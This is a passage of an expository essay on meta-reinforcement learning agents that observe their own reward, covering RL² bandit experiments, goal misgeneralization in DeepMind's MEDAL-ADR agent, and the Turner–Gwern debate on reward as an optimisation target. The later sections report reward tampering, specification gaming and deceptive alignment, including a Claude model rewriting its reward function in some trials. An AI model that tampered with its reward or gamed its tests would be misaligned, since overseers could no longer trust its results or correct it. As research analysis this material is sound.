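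In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the agent on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, with both arms' reward probabilities drawn at random. They then set the learning rate to zero, which freezes the weights, and gave the agent 300 new bandits. It still shifted its pulls toward the better arm. Regret is the reward a player loses by not always pulling the best arm. The agent had less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, which is close to ideal play. These results average the best five of 100 training runs, so they show what the method can achieve more than what a typical run achieves.

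When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward from the inputs, performance fell to chance on every bandit task, even the easiest. The reward is the only input that can distinguish a good arm from a bad one. By contrast, deleting the reward variable has no effect on a frozen DQN or PPO agent.

Outer learning also determines what the network does with a given reward. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on two-armed bandits whose reward probabilities always added up to 1, so a failure on the left arm was evidence in favour of the right arm. On these bandits, the agents beat others trained on unrelated arms and did about as well as the Gittins index. They did worse on bandits with unrelated arms, because they still treated a failure on one arm as evidence in favour of the other.

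### How well does inner learning work?

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with hand-designed bandit algorithms. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff for each arm from its current estimates and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB1 pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, which favours arms it has rarely tried. The Gittins index is optimal for a game that never ends and discounts later rewards, though in practice researchers have to approximate it. The table shows the average total reward over 1,000 bandits.

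| Arms | Pulls | Random play | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With five arms and ten pulls, RL² scored 6.7 against 6.6 for the Gittins index. A player who knew the probabilities in advance would average about 8.3, but ten pulls give any learner little chance to find the best arm. RL² can slightly outscore the Gittins index here because it is trained on games of exactly ten pulls, while the index is designed for endless games.

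RL² fell behind the Gittins index in the hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls. It scored 438.9 against the index's 463.7, achieving 88 per cent of the index's improvement over random play. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate recorded play by the Gittins index, and it matched the index's performance. The network was therefore capable of the better strategy, but the outer learning had failed to find it.

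"RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning" also tests the agent on tasks in which an action affects later rewards as well as the immediate one. Each task had ten states and five actions, with random rewards and random rules for moving between states, and each episode lasted ten steps. Over a trial of 10 episodes, RL² collected a total reward of 156.2. The best competing algorithm, which adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, collected 150.2, and random play collected 100.1. Ten episodes provide only 100 observations for 50 combinations of state and action, so an agent has to settle on a strategy with little evidence, and RL² had learned in training when to do so.

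In trials of 100 episodes, the order reversed. RL² scored 1,913.7, and the best competing algorithm, an optimistic variant of Thompson sampling, scored 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues suggest that the outer problem gets harder as trials get longer. An early action can then affect rewards hundreds of steps later, and the training signal has to link the action to those rewards.

### When the good arm moves

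In these tasks the payoffs stay fixed for the whole trial. The value of a reward input is easier to see when the payoffs change, as in a two-armed bandit where the good arm pays with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1. Before each pull there is a 0.05 chance that the arms swap payoff probabilities, and the agent is not told when they do.

An ideal player needs to keep only one number, the probability *b* that the arm it is pulling is the good one. After a long run of wins, *b* is about 0.95. It cannot go higher, because a swap may always have happened since the last pull. If the arm now fails to pay, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

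$$b_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.1\,b}{0.1\,b + 0.9\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.095}{0.095 + 0.045} \approx 0.68$$

The player should therefore stay after one failure, since the arm is still more likely good than bad. The arms may swap before the next pull, which lowers the belief to 0.95 × 0.68 + 0.05 × 0.32 ≈ 0.66. If the second pull also fails, updating from 0.66 with the same formula as for the first failure gives about 0.18, so the player should switch. Pulling either arm gives the same information about which one is good, so the player should always pull the likelier one.

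If the new arm gives a reward, the player's belief in it rises to about 0.97. If it fails on the first pull, the belief drops to about 0.29 and the player switches back immediately. The right response to a failure depends on what came before it, so the player needs memory as well as the latest reward. A recurrent network that receives its actions and rewards as inputs can learn to keep something equivalent to *b* in its hidden state.

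Unlike an RL² agent, a policy without inputs or memory cannot adapt while its weights are frozen. Suppose such a policy has a single weight θ and pulls the left arm with probability π = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After training while the left arm was good, it pulls left 99 per cent of the time. If θ is frozen when the arms swap, the policy will still pull left 99 per cent of the time, however many pulls fail.

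If training continues, the preference does change, but slowly. Assume that the arms swap once and then stay where they are. The expected reward of a pull is 0.1π + 0.9(1 − π), and its gradient with respect to θ is −0.8π(1 − π). With a learning rate of 0.1, following the expected gradient lowers θ by 0.08π(1 − π) per pull. The weight starts at ln 99 ≈ 4.60 and has to reach 0, the point of indifference between the arms. Because 1/(π(1 − π)) equals 2 + e^θ + e^(−θ), the number of pulls is approximately

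$$\frac{1}{0.08}\int_0^{\ln 99}\left(2 + e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta}\right)d\theta = \frac{9.19 + 98 + 0.99}{0.08} \approx 1{,}350$$

The policy takes almost 1,190 of these pulls to get from 99 per cent down to 90, because the gradient is tiny when the policy is nearly certain (π(1 − π) is only 0.0099 at the start). A higher learning rate would reduce the number of pulls in proportion, but even at ten times the rate the policy would need about 135, compared with two for the ideal player. In the original game, where the arms swap every 20 pulls on average, they would have swapped about 68 times before the policy with the original learning rate gave both arms equal probability.

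If the ideal player's reward input in this example breaks and always reads zero, the player treats every pull as a failure. It switches arms after two pulls and then switches at every pull. The arms still give rewards as before, but the player now averages 0.5 reward per pull, no better than random play.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment. Two arms gave rewards with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, and *p* jumped during the trial, often in some trials and rarely in others. The agent could infer which kind of trial it was in only from its rewards. With frozen weights, it had less regret than Thompson sampling, UCB and the best version of a rule that moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome. When the researchers fitted rules of this kind to the agent's choices, the fitted fraction was larger in trials where *p* jumped often, so the agent gave recent rewards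 more weight in those trials.

### Reward as a clue

In all these tasks, a high reward also suggests that the arm that gave it is a good one. Wang and colleagues designed another bandit in which a low reward can identify the best arm. It has eleven arms and lasts five pulls. One of the first ten arms, chosen at random, gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm gives a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the winner.

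For a single pull, the eleventh arm is the worst choice, with an average reward of 0.55 compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the others. Over five pulls, a player who tries the ordinary arms one by one, and stays with the winning arm if they find it, can expect a total of 11. A player who starts with the eleventh arm finds out which arm wins and can expect 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. The trained agent learned this strategy, pulling the eleventh arm first and then the winning arm for the remaining four pulls.

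The agent uses the reward as information about the task. It accepted a small reward because of what the amount revealed. Whether such agents also come to pursue reward for its own sake is a separate question. Wang and colleagues made the information easy to read by giving the agent a separate input for each possible reward value. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) gave an RL² agent the same kind of task without this encoding. The agent learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use the information it gained.

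A negative reward can be as useful as a positive one. Wang and colleagues adapted an experiment that Harry Harlow ran with monkeys in 1949. The agent repeatedly chooses between two unfamiliar pictures, which swap sides at random. One picture always gives a reward of 1 and the other −1. The first choice can only be a guess, but from the second choice on, successful agents always picked the rewarded picture, whichever one they had tried first. The test used pictures that had never appeared in training, and the learning rate was zero. With the best settings, 43 per cent of training runs reached top performance when the network had two LSTM layers, and 26 per cent when it had one.

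### What the hidden state contains

The switched-arm example suggests that an RL² agent's hidden state works as a belief about the current task. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested this idea by replacing the hidden state with the information it was supposed to contain. Their control agent, RL¹, lost its hidden state after every episode, but from the second episode on, its observations included the identity of the current task.

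The first test had two tasks. In one, the left arm always gave a reward of 1 and the right arm 0, and in the other the rewards were reversed. Each trial lasted ten pulls. An ideal player guesses once and then always wins, for an average of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 points. RL² and RL¹ both scored 9.5. In the second test, the agents had to find a goal at one end of a corridor. Both searched in the first episode and walked straight to the goal in the next. Alver and Precup concluded that the information the RL² agent carries between episodes is a belief about which task it is in.

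On this view, the reward input works as evidence, as it did in the calculation with two arms. The belief is about the task, and these experiments provide no evidence on whether an agent has information about its own training. Alver and Precup use the same idea to explain several failures that others had reported. RL² agents do badly when rewards are rare, because a stream of zeros does not help them narrow down the task. An agent trained to walk a simulated ant forwards could not learn to walk it backwards, because its training had never included "backwards" as a possible task.

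The two tests are very small, and equal scores show less than Alver and Precup claim. The scores show that the hidden state carries enough information to identify the task, but it may also carry much else. Kuo and colleagues investigated this with six kinds of task for which they could compute ideal play. They trained small networks to translate the agent's hidden state into the ideal player's belief, and others to translate the belief back. If the state and the belief were equivalent, both translations would work.

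RL² came close to ideal reward in most of the tasks, including bandits whose arms change over time, but translating ideal beliefs into its hidden states worked badly. This is expected if the hidden state keeps distinctions that don't matter for good play. For a bandit with fixed probabilities, a win followed by a loss on the same arm should leave the same belief as a loss followed by a win, but a network may store the two histories differently. Alver and Precup's description is therefore more accurate about how the agent uses its memory than about exactly what the memory contains.

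Kuo and colleagues got closer to the ideal belief by adding a network component that learns to predict the next observation and reward. Reward then has a third role, as a label for these predictions, much as in UNREAL. The modified agent solved the eleven-armed task. It was also the only one to approach ideal play in the hardest version of a game in which the player listens for a moving tiger behind one of two doors.

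### When agents learn to do without reward

An agent can receive reward at every step and still end up with fixed behavior. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) shows when this happens. Its bandit has a safe arm that always gives a reward of 0 and a risky arm whose average reward changes from trial to trial. That average comes from a normal distribution centred on −1, so the risky arm is usually the worse choice. Individual rewards also vary randomly around the average.

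The player gives up about 1 point for each exploratory pull of the risky arm. Exploring is worthwhile only if the arm turns out to be good, the player can recognise this despite the noise, and enough pulls remain to benefit from it. Lange and Sprekeler calculated the best number of exploratory pulls and found a sharp boundary between conditions where the ideal player explores and conditions where it never pulls the risky arm.

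Whether exploring is worthwhile depends partly on how much the tasks differ. If the risky arm's average reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 across trials, it beats the safe arm in only about 2 per cent of them, so exploring is a waste. With a standard deviation of 2, it beats the safe arm in about 31 per cent. Even then, learning may not be worthwhile if rewards are very noisy or the trial is short, because the agent would find out which arm is better too late to benefit.

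Trained RL² agents, which received their last reward, last action and a time stamp as inputs, explored in roughly the parts of the grid of conditions where the theory predicted they should. In the other conditions they always pulled the safe arm, even in tests where the risky one was better. The hidden states of these agents settled into a single pattern, while those of the agents that explored and learned settled into one of two, depending on which arm was better.

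Near the boundary, the same training could produce agents that learn or agents that don't. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, on tasks where learning was the slightly better strategy. Some never pulled the risky arm, and the others explored and learned. So knowing an agent's inputs, tasks and training algorithm is not always enough to predict whether it will use its reward.

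An agent that always pulls the safe arm receives 0 every time, so its reward input never varies. The experiment therefore does not show whether the non-learners would ignore other rewards. Testing this would require feeding the network an unexpected reward value and observing its next actions.

The length of a trial also mattered in a grid world with a small reward at a fixed place and larger ones at places that changed between trials. Whenever an agent reached a reward, the program returned it to the start. Agents trained on short trials went to the small reward repeatedly. Agents trained on longer trials searched for the larger rewards, but turned to the nearby small one when too little time remained to reach a distant one. Agents did worse when their test trials were much longer or shorter than their training trials.

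### RL² in 2026

The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) presents RL² as the earliest and simplest landmark among memory-based meta-learners. It reports near-ideal play on bandits but weak results on several simulated walking tasks and on Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks. The survey then traces RL²'s successors up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. One successor, VariBAD, gives the policy an explicit probability distribution over possible tasks. Another, TrMRL, replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, which can look back at individual past steps instead of compressing them all into one hidden state.

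The inputs have hardly changed. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of memory. Every agent received its last action and reward, as in RL², and ran with frozen weights. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a hidden door, and should remember where they are. Training trials lasted 500 steps, but some tests lasted 4,000. The table gives the number of doors reached per 500 steps.

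| Memory | Trial of training length | End of a 4,000-step trial, same room | Later rooms, when the room changes every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, as in RL² | 29.6 | 40.6 | 1.6 |
| Transformer that keeps the full history | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Transformer with a short buffer and a fixed-size summary | 29.1 | 46.0 | 9.4 |

The GRU did well against the full-history transformer, although its memory took up only 3.1 kilobytes, compared with the transformer's 24.6 megabytes. None of the agents adapted well when the room changed during a trial. Even the best agent, which was designed for long trials, recovered in only about a third of new rooms. Training had always cleared the memory before a new room, so the agents had never had to discard what they had learned about an old one.

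The same experiments give more direct evidence about memory than Alver and Precup's comparison of scores. Wang, Xue and colleagues took the summary their agent had built up in one room and put it into the memory of an agent in another room. On its next attempt, the second agent tended to go to where the key had been in the first room. The weights were the same in both rooms, so the difference in behaviour came from the memory.

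Researchers have also applied the method to language models, which keep their history as text in the context window. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a small model over trials of up to three attempts at the same problem. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection that it can read during the next one, and its weights stay fixed throughout the trial. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the model succeeded within three attempts 55.9 per cent of the time, compared with 44.1 per cent for the best result from ordinary reinforcement learning. In Minesweeper, trial-based training did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on the first attempt (44.1 against 52.0 per cent) but better within three (74.4 against 55.1), as one would expect from an agent that spends its first attempt gathering information.

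These gains came from tasks of the same kinds as in training. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained a model on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested it on two others, the code-breaking game Mastermind and a maze. In Mastermind, the model succeeded on its third attempt in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for the same model after ordinary training on single attempts and about 27 per cent for the original model without either kind of training. In the maze, the figures were 55, 45 and 22 per cent respectively.

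Here the training signal is the number of successful attempts in the trial, and Lin and colleagues leave out any finer rewards that a game provides. The model's input is instead text from the game, such as a message of congratulation on reaching the goal. The model can learn from such a message during a trial, but it has to infer from the wording that it has succeeded.

The objective has begun to change as well. RL² adds up the reward of the whole trial, so a wasteful search in the first episode lowers the total. *MAGE* (2026), a framework for training language models in games with other players, uses only the reward of the final episode. A defeat in an earlier episode therefore affects training only through what the model does differently afterwards.

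## Does an agent that observes reward come to pursue it?

An RL² agent uses its reward input to find out which task it faces, which does not make reward its goal. However, safety researchers have worried that an agent that observes its reward will start to pursue the reward itself, and will then prefer a false reward reading to completing the task.

### A light for reproductive success

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised this possibility in an online discussion that included Hubinger. They were discussing an argument that the reward function cannot be a policy's objective because the policy has no direct access to reward. Ngo asked what would happen if programmers gave an agent that access during training. This would be like a person having a small light in the corner of their vision that comes on whenever they do something that increases the number or fitness of their descendants.

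Ngo expected an agent with a running record of its rewards to judge better which courses of action are promising. It would still have to make its own plans on difficult tasks, and the programmers would eventually have to remove the record for the agent to work unsupervised. But Ngo also thought such an agent would probably be more likely to tamper with the physical process that produces its reward, because it could form goals about the reward itself. Humans had no concept of genetic fitness while they evolved, so evolution could not easily make them care about it directly. If a light had shown them their fitness, they might have come to care about the light, and discovered only later that a physical calculation produced it.

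The analogy needs both the light, which corresponds to an RL² agent's reward input, and natural selection, which corresponds to the outer learning. Natural selection, not the light itself, would change people's inherited motives, by favouring those whose responses to the light left them with more descendants.

Another participant asked how anyone could compute such a light, since whether joining a start-up raises a person's fitness depends on what the person does afterwards. Ngo answered that in reinforcement learning the light is the reward that the environment already provides. The participant pointed out that some agents get a reward only at the end. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, received one reward at the end of each game, too late to show it to the agent during that game. The participant then suggested solving this by joining several games into one long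 episode, so that the agent sees the results of earlier games while it plays later ones. RL² trials already have this structure.

### Hubinger's test

Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* describes an experiment on this question. Researchers alter the previous-step reward that a trained agent observes, then measure how far it continues to optimise the original reward and how far it switches to the altered one. The agent has an LSTM or a transformer so that it can track its return over many steps.

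Hubinger wanted two further agents for comparison. One never receives its reward as an input, and the other is shown in advance the reward each available action would bring. Researchers could also scramble the reward input by adding noise or passing it through a random network.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each apple during training, and its input shows each point. At test time, the input shows 1 for pears and 0 for apples. Hubinger's prediction depends on where the agent's goal is specified. If training wrote the goal into the weights, which Hubinger calls internalization, the agent should either keep collecting apples or do badly at collecting either fruit. If the weights only direct the agent to pursue whatever a certain part of its input or its picture of the world indicates, which Hubinger calls modeling, it should switch to pears.

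Modeling comes in two forms. A corrigible agent pursues what the signal indicates because that is its goal, while a deceptively aligned agent does so only to get through training unchanged. Both would collect pears, at least while the deceptive agent believed it was still being trained. A switch to pears would therefore show that the agent follows its reward input, but not why it does.

Hubinger described the proposals as a brain dump, reported no run of this one, and invited readers to take it on. Anyone who does will need to choose the task carefully. For example, in a bandit whose two arms always pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a trained RL² agent soon settles on the better arm and wins about nine pulls in ten. If its input is then inverted, so that it sees a 1 for every loss and a 0 for every win, the frozen network receives the same inputs as if the arms had changed places. It should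 settle on the worse arm, where it wins about one pull in ten but sees a 1 on about nine in ten.

By Hubinger's criterion, this agent follows the altered reward and fails at the original one, which is what modeling predicts. But the agent may only be using the number as evidence about which arm is good. In that case, the inverted input gave it a false belief, and the result doesn't show whether it wants the number. A bandit experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because doing the task in a bandit means getting reward. The opposite result can also mislead, because an agent that never learned to use its reward input would ignore it and look as if it had an internalised goal.

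### An agent that followed its partner into penalties

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes an agent, MEDAL-ADR, that meets several of Hubinger's conditions. The researchers built it for a different purpose, which was to pick up a skill on the spot by watching someone else. The name refers to the components of its training.

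The agent moves through a simulated landscape with obstacles and coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a hidden circular order that changes every episode. The first sphere always gives 1 point. After that, a correct next sphere gives 1 point, while a wrong one deducts 1 point and becomes the new starting point. The reverse order also counts, so every sphere has two correct neighbours. A scripted expert averaged 23.5 points in a five-sphere game on flat ground.

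The agent senses nearby objects and their distances, has an LSTM memory, and observes its own reward. Bhoopchand and colleagues took this arrangement from Duan and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues, so MEDAL-ADR is closely related to RL². During training, a scripted expert often accompanies the agent and visits the spheres in the right order. The expert disappears and reappears at random, and the agent has to remember the route while the expert is gone.

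The agent receives no reward for following its partner. But an extra training task requires the network to predict the partner's position from its memory, which pushes the network to keep track of the partner.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the trained agent with new partners. They used worlds of 32 by 32 metres with obstacles and five spheres, kept the partner present throughout, and ran 100 random seeds for each kind of partner. The partners were the expert, one that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong next sphere.

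The agent followed the anti-expert and was penalized repeatedly, although its input included the penalties. It ended with a clearly negative score, far below the 0 or 1 point that, according to Shah and colleagues, an agent usually gets by doing nothing or acting at random.

They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. They define a goal by behaviour, so the network need not represent it anywhere. With the anti-expert, the agent steered competently around the obstacles but went to the wrong spheres, whereas it got stuck when they turned its observations upside down.

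The penalties were enough to work out the right order. With five spheres, each sphere has two right neighbours and two wrong ones. Suppose the partner visits spheres A, B, C, D and E in turn and every move brings a penalty. B, C and D then have two known wrong neighbours each, while A and E have only one, so A and E must be wrong neighbours of each other. All five wrong pairs are now known, and the remaining pairs give the right order A, C, E, B, D. Even after a single penalty, a player who stopped following the partner and picked one of the three untried spheres at random would be right two times in three.

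The agent could have done better without this reasoning, simply by not touching the spheres. Reinforcement learning can produce that behaviour in this environment, since an agent that Bhoopchand and colleagues trained without a partner learned to avoid the spheres altogether.

Shah and colleagues changed the partner and kept the reward input truthful, so they did not run Hubinger's test. The result still counts against a strong version of Ngo's suggestion, because this agent observed its reward throughout training and did not end up guiding its behavior by it. But Ngo claimed that an agent with a reward input is more likely to form goals about reward than one without it, and Shah and colleagues did not train a second agent without the input. They also did not remove the input to see whether the agent used it at all. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a neuron in the agent's memory that becomes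 active whenever the agent is inside a sphere, whether or not the sphere brought a reward, which suggests that reward had little weight.

There is another way to explain the result. The agent may have been sensitive to reward and still had no reason to doubt its partner, since every partner in training had been nearly perfect. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Assume that a share *p* of partners are misleading, that an agent following a misleading partner gets a penalty at every sphere, and that an agent following a good one gets a penalty one time in twenty by accident. After one penalty, the probability that the partner is misleading is

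$$\frac{p}{p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

If one partner in ten is misleading, this comes to 0.69, and a second penalty in a row raises it to 0.98. If *p* is zero, as it effectively was in training, it stays at zero after any number of penalties. An ideal player with that history would keep following its partner and attribute the penalties to its own mistakes, while still trying to get reward.

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose a remedy that fits this explanation. They suggest training with varied partners, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, so that the agent learns whom to copy and when to explore alone. Shah and colleagues did not retrain MEDAL-ADR, but they tried varied training on CoinRun, the platform game with the coin at the end of the level. An agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever they put it. They add that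 designers would have to anticipate every kind of variety that matters, which is hard even in image classification.

### The same design with a different curriculum

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the work, also contains evidence for the other side. It describes another agent, called MEDAL, with the same inputs and memory as MEDAL-ADR but different training tasks. MEDAL-ADR's curriculum keeps making the worlds harder, whereas this MEDAL agent practised one simple kind of game, with four spheres in a small empty world.

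To follow its progress, they measured how much the agent gained from the expert:

$$\mathrm{CT} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

*E* is the expert's score, and the three *A* terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only. If an agent can only follow the expert, it scores about as much as the expert in the first case, nothing in the second, and half as much in the third, so its CT is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route after the expert leaves reaches 1. An agent that needs no expert has a CT near 0, because its score is the same in all three cases.

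During training, CT rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the expert, then towards 1 as it learned to remember. It then fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the agent had stopped depending on the expert. Instead, the agent tried out an order, worked out the right one from the results, and repeated it for the rest of the episode. It outscored the expert, partly because the expert was a scripted bot that went to the centre of each sphere when a touch was enough.

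An agent alone in this world can tell only from its reward whether it chose the right sphere, so MEDAL must have been using its reward input by this stage. The game made this easy to learn. With four spheres, the only wrong move from any sphere is to the one opposite it in the circular order, so a single penalty reveals the whole order. If the move from A to B is wrong, the order must be A, C, B, D.

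MEDAL-ADR never reached this stage. Its curriculum makes the worlds harder whenever CT rises above a threshold, and *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand et al.) credits this stream of new tasks with preventing the fall in CT. But the resulting agent could not solve the task alone. It copied a wrong route from its partner and kept repeating it after the partner had left.

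Two agents with the same reward input thus came to treat it differently because they had trained on different tasks, much as Lange and Sprekeler's bandit players did. The comparison is limited because the curve with the late fall in CT comes from one representative run, and Shah and colleagues paired only MEDAL-ADR with the anti-expert. MEDAL would have been more informative to test, since it had learned what a penalty means.

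### Turner's argument

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents will generally not come to value reward above all else. His reason was that, during training, reward strengthens the computations that led to a rewarded action, and those computations are mostly about something other than reward.

Turner's example is a robot that learns to put trash away while a person presses a button to reward it. The network is processing trash at those moments, so the updates strengthen routines such as grabbing a piece of trash in the centre of the view. If the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because no update has strengthened a decision made for the button's sake. Its goal is now to put trash away, so it would even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would strengthen button-pressing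 and the robot would then put away less trash.

One objection is that training selects agents for high reward and so must select agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that head for red objects as much as agents that want reward.

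Another objection is that certain learning algorithms provably end up with the best possible policy for any reward function. Turner answers that these proofs assume conditions that don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

The evolutionary reply doesn't apply to Ngo's case, since Ngo's point was that animals lacked the light. Turner's own mechanism may support Ngo here. Turner allows that a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be can become more driven by reward, because the reward strengthens the thought that preceded it. Turner anticipates the question of why an agent wouldn't start with such thoughts, and asks in return why it wouldn't equally start with thoughts about the colour of the walls. That is a fair answer for the robot, but it fails for an RL² agent, because consulting the reward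 input helps the agent find the good arm and consulting the wall does not. The updates will therefore strengthen computations that consult reward.

Turner limited the claim in several ways. People care about reward to some degree, and Turner expects generally intelligent agents to care about it too, as a weaker, secondary value. The theoretical agent AIXI does maximise reward, though Turner considers it irrelevant to systems that people train. In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO. Model-free methods learn from past rewards which actions to take, whereas model-based methods predict the consequences of actions and pick the action with the best ones.

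### Gwern's reply

The writer Gwern answered that the claim fails even within these limits, because a model-free outer algorithm can produce a network whose inner algorithm is model-based and optimises reward. In Gwern's main example, the bandit whose arms swap, a recurrent network with frozen weights changes arms after a few losses, while a network without memory does not. Gwern compares the recurrent network to a person who hears that the cheese has moved and goes straight to the new place. RL² agents fall within Turner's limits because Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained theirs with model-free policy-gradient methods.

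Gwern also uses the evolutionary example to argue against inferring a system's nature from that of the algorithm that produced it. Evolution cannot plan, yet it produced people who plan how to win a game of Go. Conversely, a model-based algorithm can produce a model-free policy. Gwern thinks the outcome depends on the data, the amount of training and other details, and considers Bhoopchand and colleagues' experiments with and without various ingredients a good illustration.

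Gwern also raises the main difficulty for this interpretation. Once the network has solved the swapping bandit, a programmer could replace it with a one-line rule that adds up recent rewards and changes arms when the total is too low. The rule behaves much like the network but contains no model of the game. Fast switching therefore shows that an agent uses its reward input, but not whether it plans.

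The two also disagree about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and searches through possible moves. Gwern holds that AlphaZero optimises the reward for winning. Turner disagrees, reserving that description for systems that work mainly by explicit search on an explicit reward criterion.

### Turner on reward hacking

When language models became known for "reward hacking", many readers took it as a refutation of Turner's 2022 claim. In a later essay, Turner argues that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. The 2022 claim was about reward optimisation, and nearly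 all the reward hacking that researchers have observed is specification gaming.

As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards changing its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. That rate is low, but tampering is only one form of reward optimisation. A model could also choose ordinary actions because it expects them to score well, and Turner acknowledges that researchers have no reliable test for this. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or it may be pursuing reward as a means to something else.

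Turner also withdrew a 2022 argument that an agent would learn about reward too late in training for the concept to become central to its goals. Language models learn the concept from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it by itself.

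### What would decide the dispute

Turner and Gwern both reject the idea that a reinforcement learning agent pursues reward by definition, and both accept that the trained system has to be judged on its own. But Turner expects agents trained with model-free policy gradients not to make reward their primary goal, while Gwern holds that some already have.

Part of this conflict comes from different uses of the word "optimise". Gwern applies it to an agent that adjusts its actions to collect as much reward as possible. Turner defines a reward optimizer by how it chooses between reward and the task. An agent in a bandit problem never faces that choice, so Gwern's example can't satisfy the definition or count against it. MEDAL-ADR did face a choice between reward and an old habit, and it kept the habit, but it had never learned to respond to penalties.

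A better experiment would start from an agent like MEDAL, which has been shown to use its reward input. During training, the researchers would mark the next correct sphere with a visible sign, so that the agent could tell which sphere to visit without its reward input. At test time they would add a pad that makes the input read 1 whenever the agent steps on it, and let the agent step on it once to learn this. They would then set the input to 0 for all the spheres. An agent that pursues a high reward input should stay on the pad, while one that pursues the task should keep visiting the marked spheres.

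Turner has set three conditions for a result of this kind. The agent must choose the signal over the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, it must try to influence the signal itself, and the behaviour must come from ordinary training, without instructions to maximise reward.

Ngo's suggestion needs one more group of agents, trained in the same worlds without the reward input. The researchers could switch the input on for these agents only at the end of training and give them a little practice so that they learn what it shows. If the agents that had always seen their reward chose the pad much more often than the new group, observing reward would have made them more likely to pursue it. If both groups kept to the spheres, Gwern could still be right that the inner learner plans, but it would be planning for the task and using reward as evidence.

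A separate test is needed to tell whether the agent plans at all. Researchers could tell the agent that the arms have swapped before it has lost a single pull, using a signal that was never paired with switching during training. An agent that only adds up past rewards would keep pulling the old arm until it began to lose.

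## What would an agent that models its reward channel do?

MEDAL and the RL² agents learned to use their reward input, but no experiment has shown that they want the reward itself. Theorists have defined agents that maximise predicted reward by construction, and the dispute between Turner and Gwern does not arise for these agents. The open question is how such an agent behaves when its actions can affect the reward channel, the process that produces and delivers the reward value.

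### AIXI

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines AIXI, the best-known agent of this kind, by combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best action when the probabilities of outcomes are known. Solomonoff's theory of induction provides those probabilities when they are unknown, by giving more weight to shorter explanations.

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle *k*, AIXI outputs an action *a* and receives a percept, which consists of an observation *o*, such as a camera image, and a reward *r*. It keeps a complete record of its actions and percepts, so reward reaches AIXI as an input, as it does in RL². It chooses its action by this formula:

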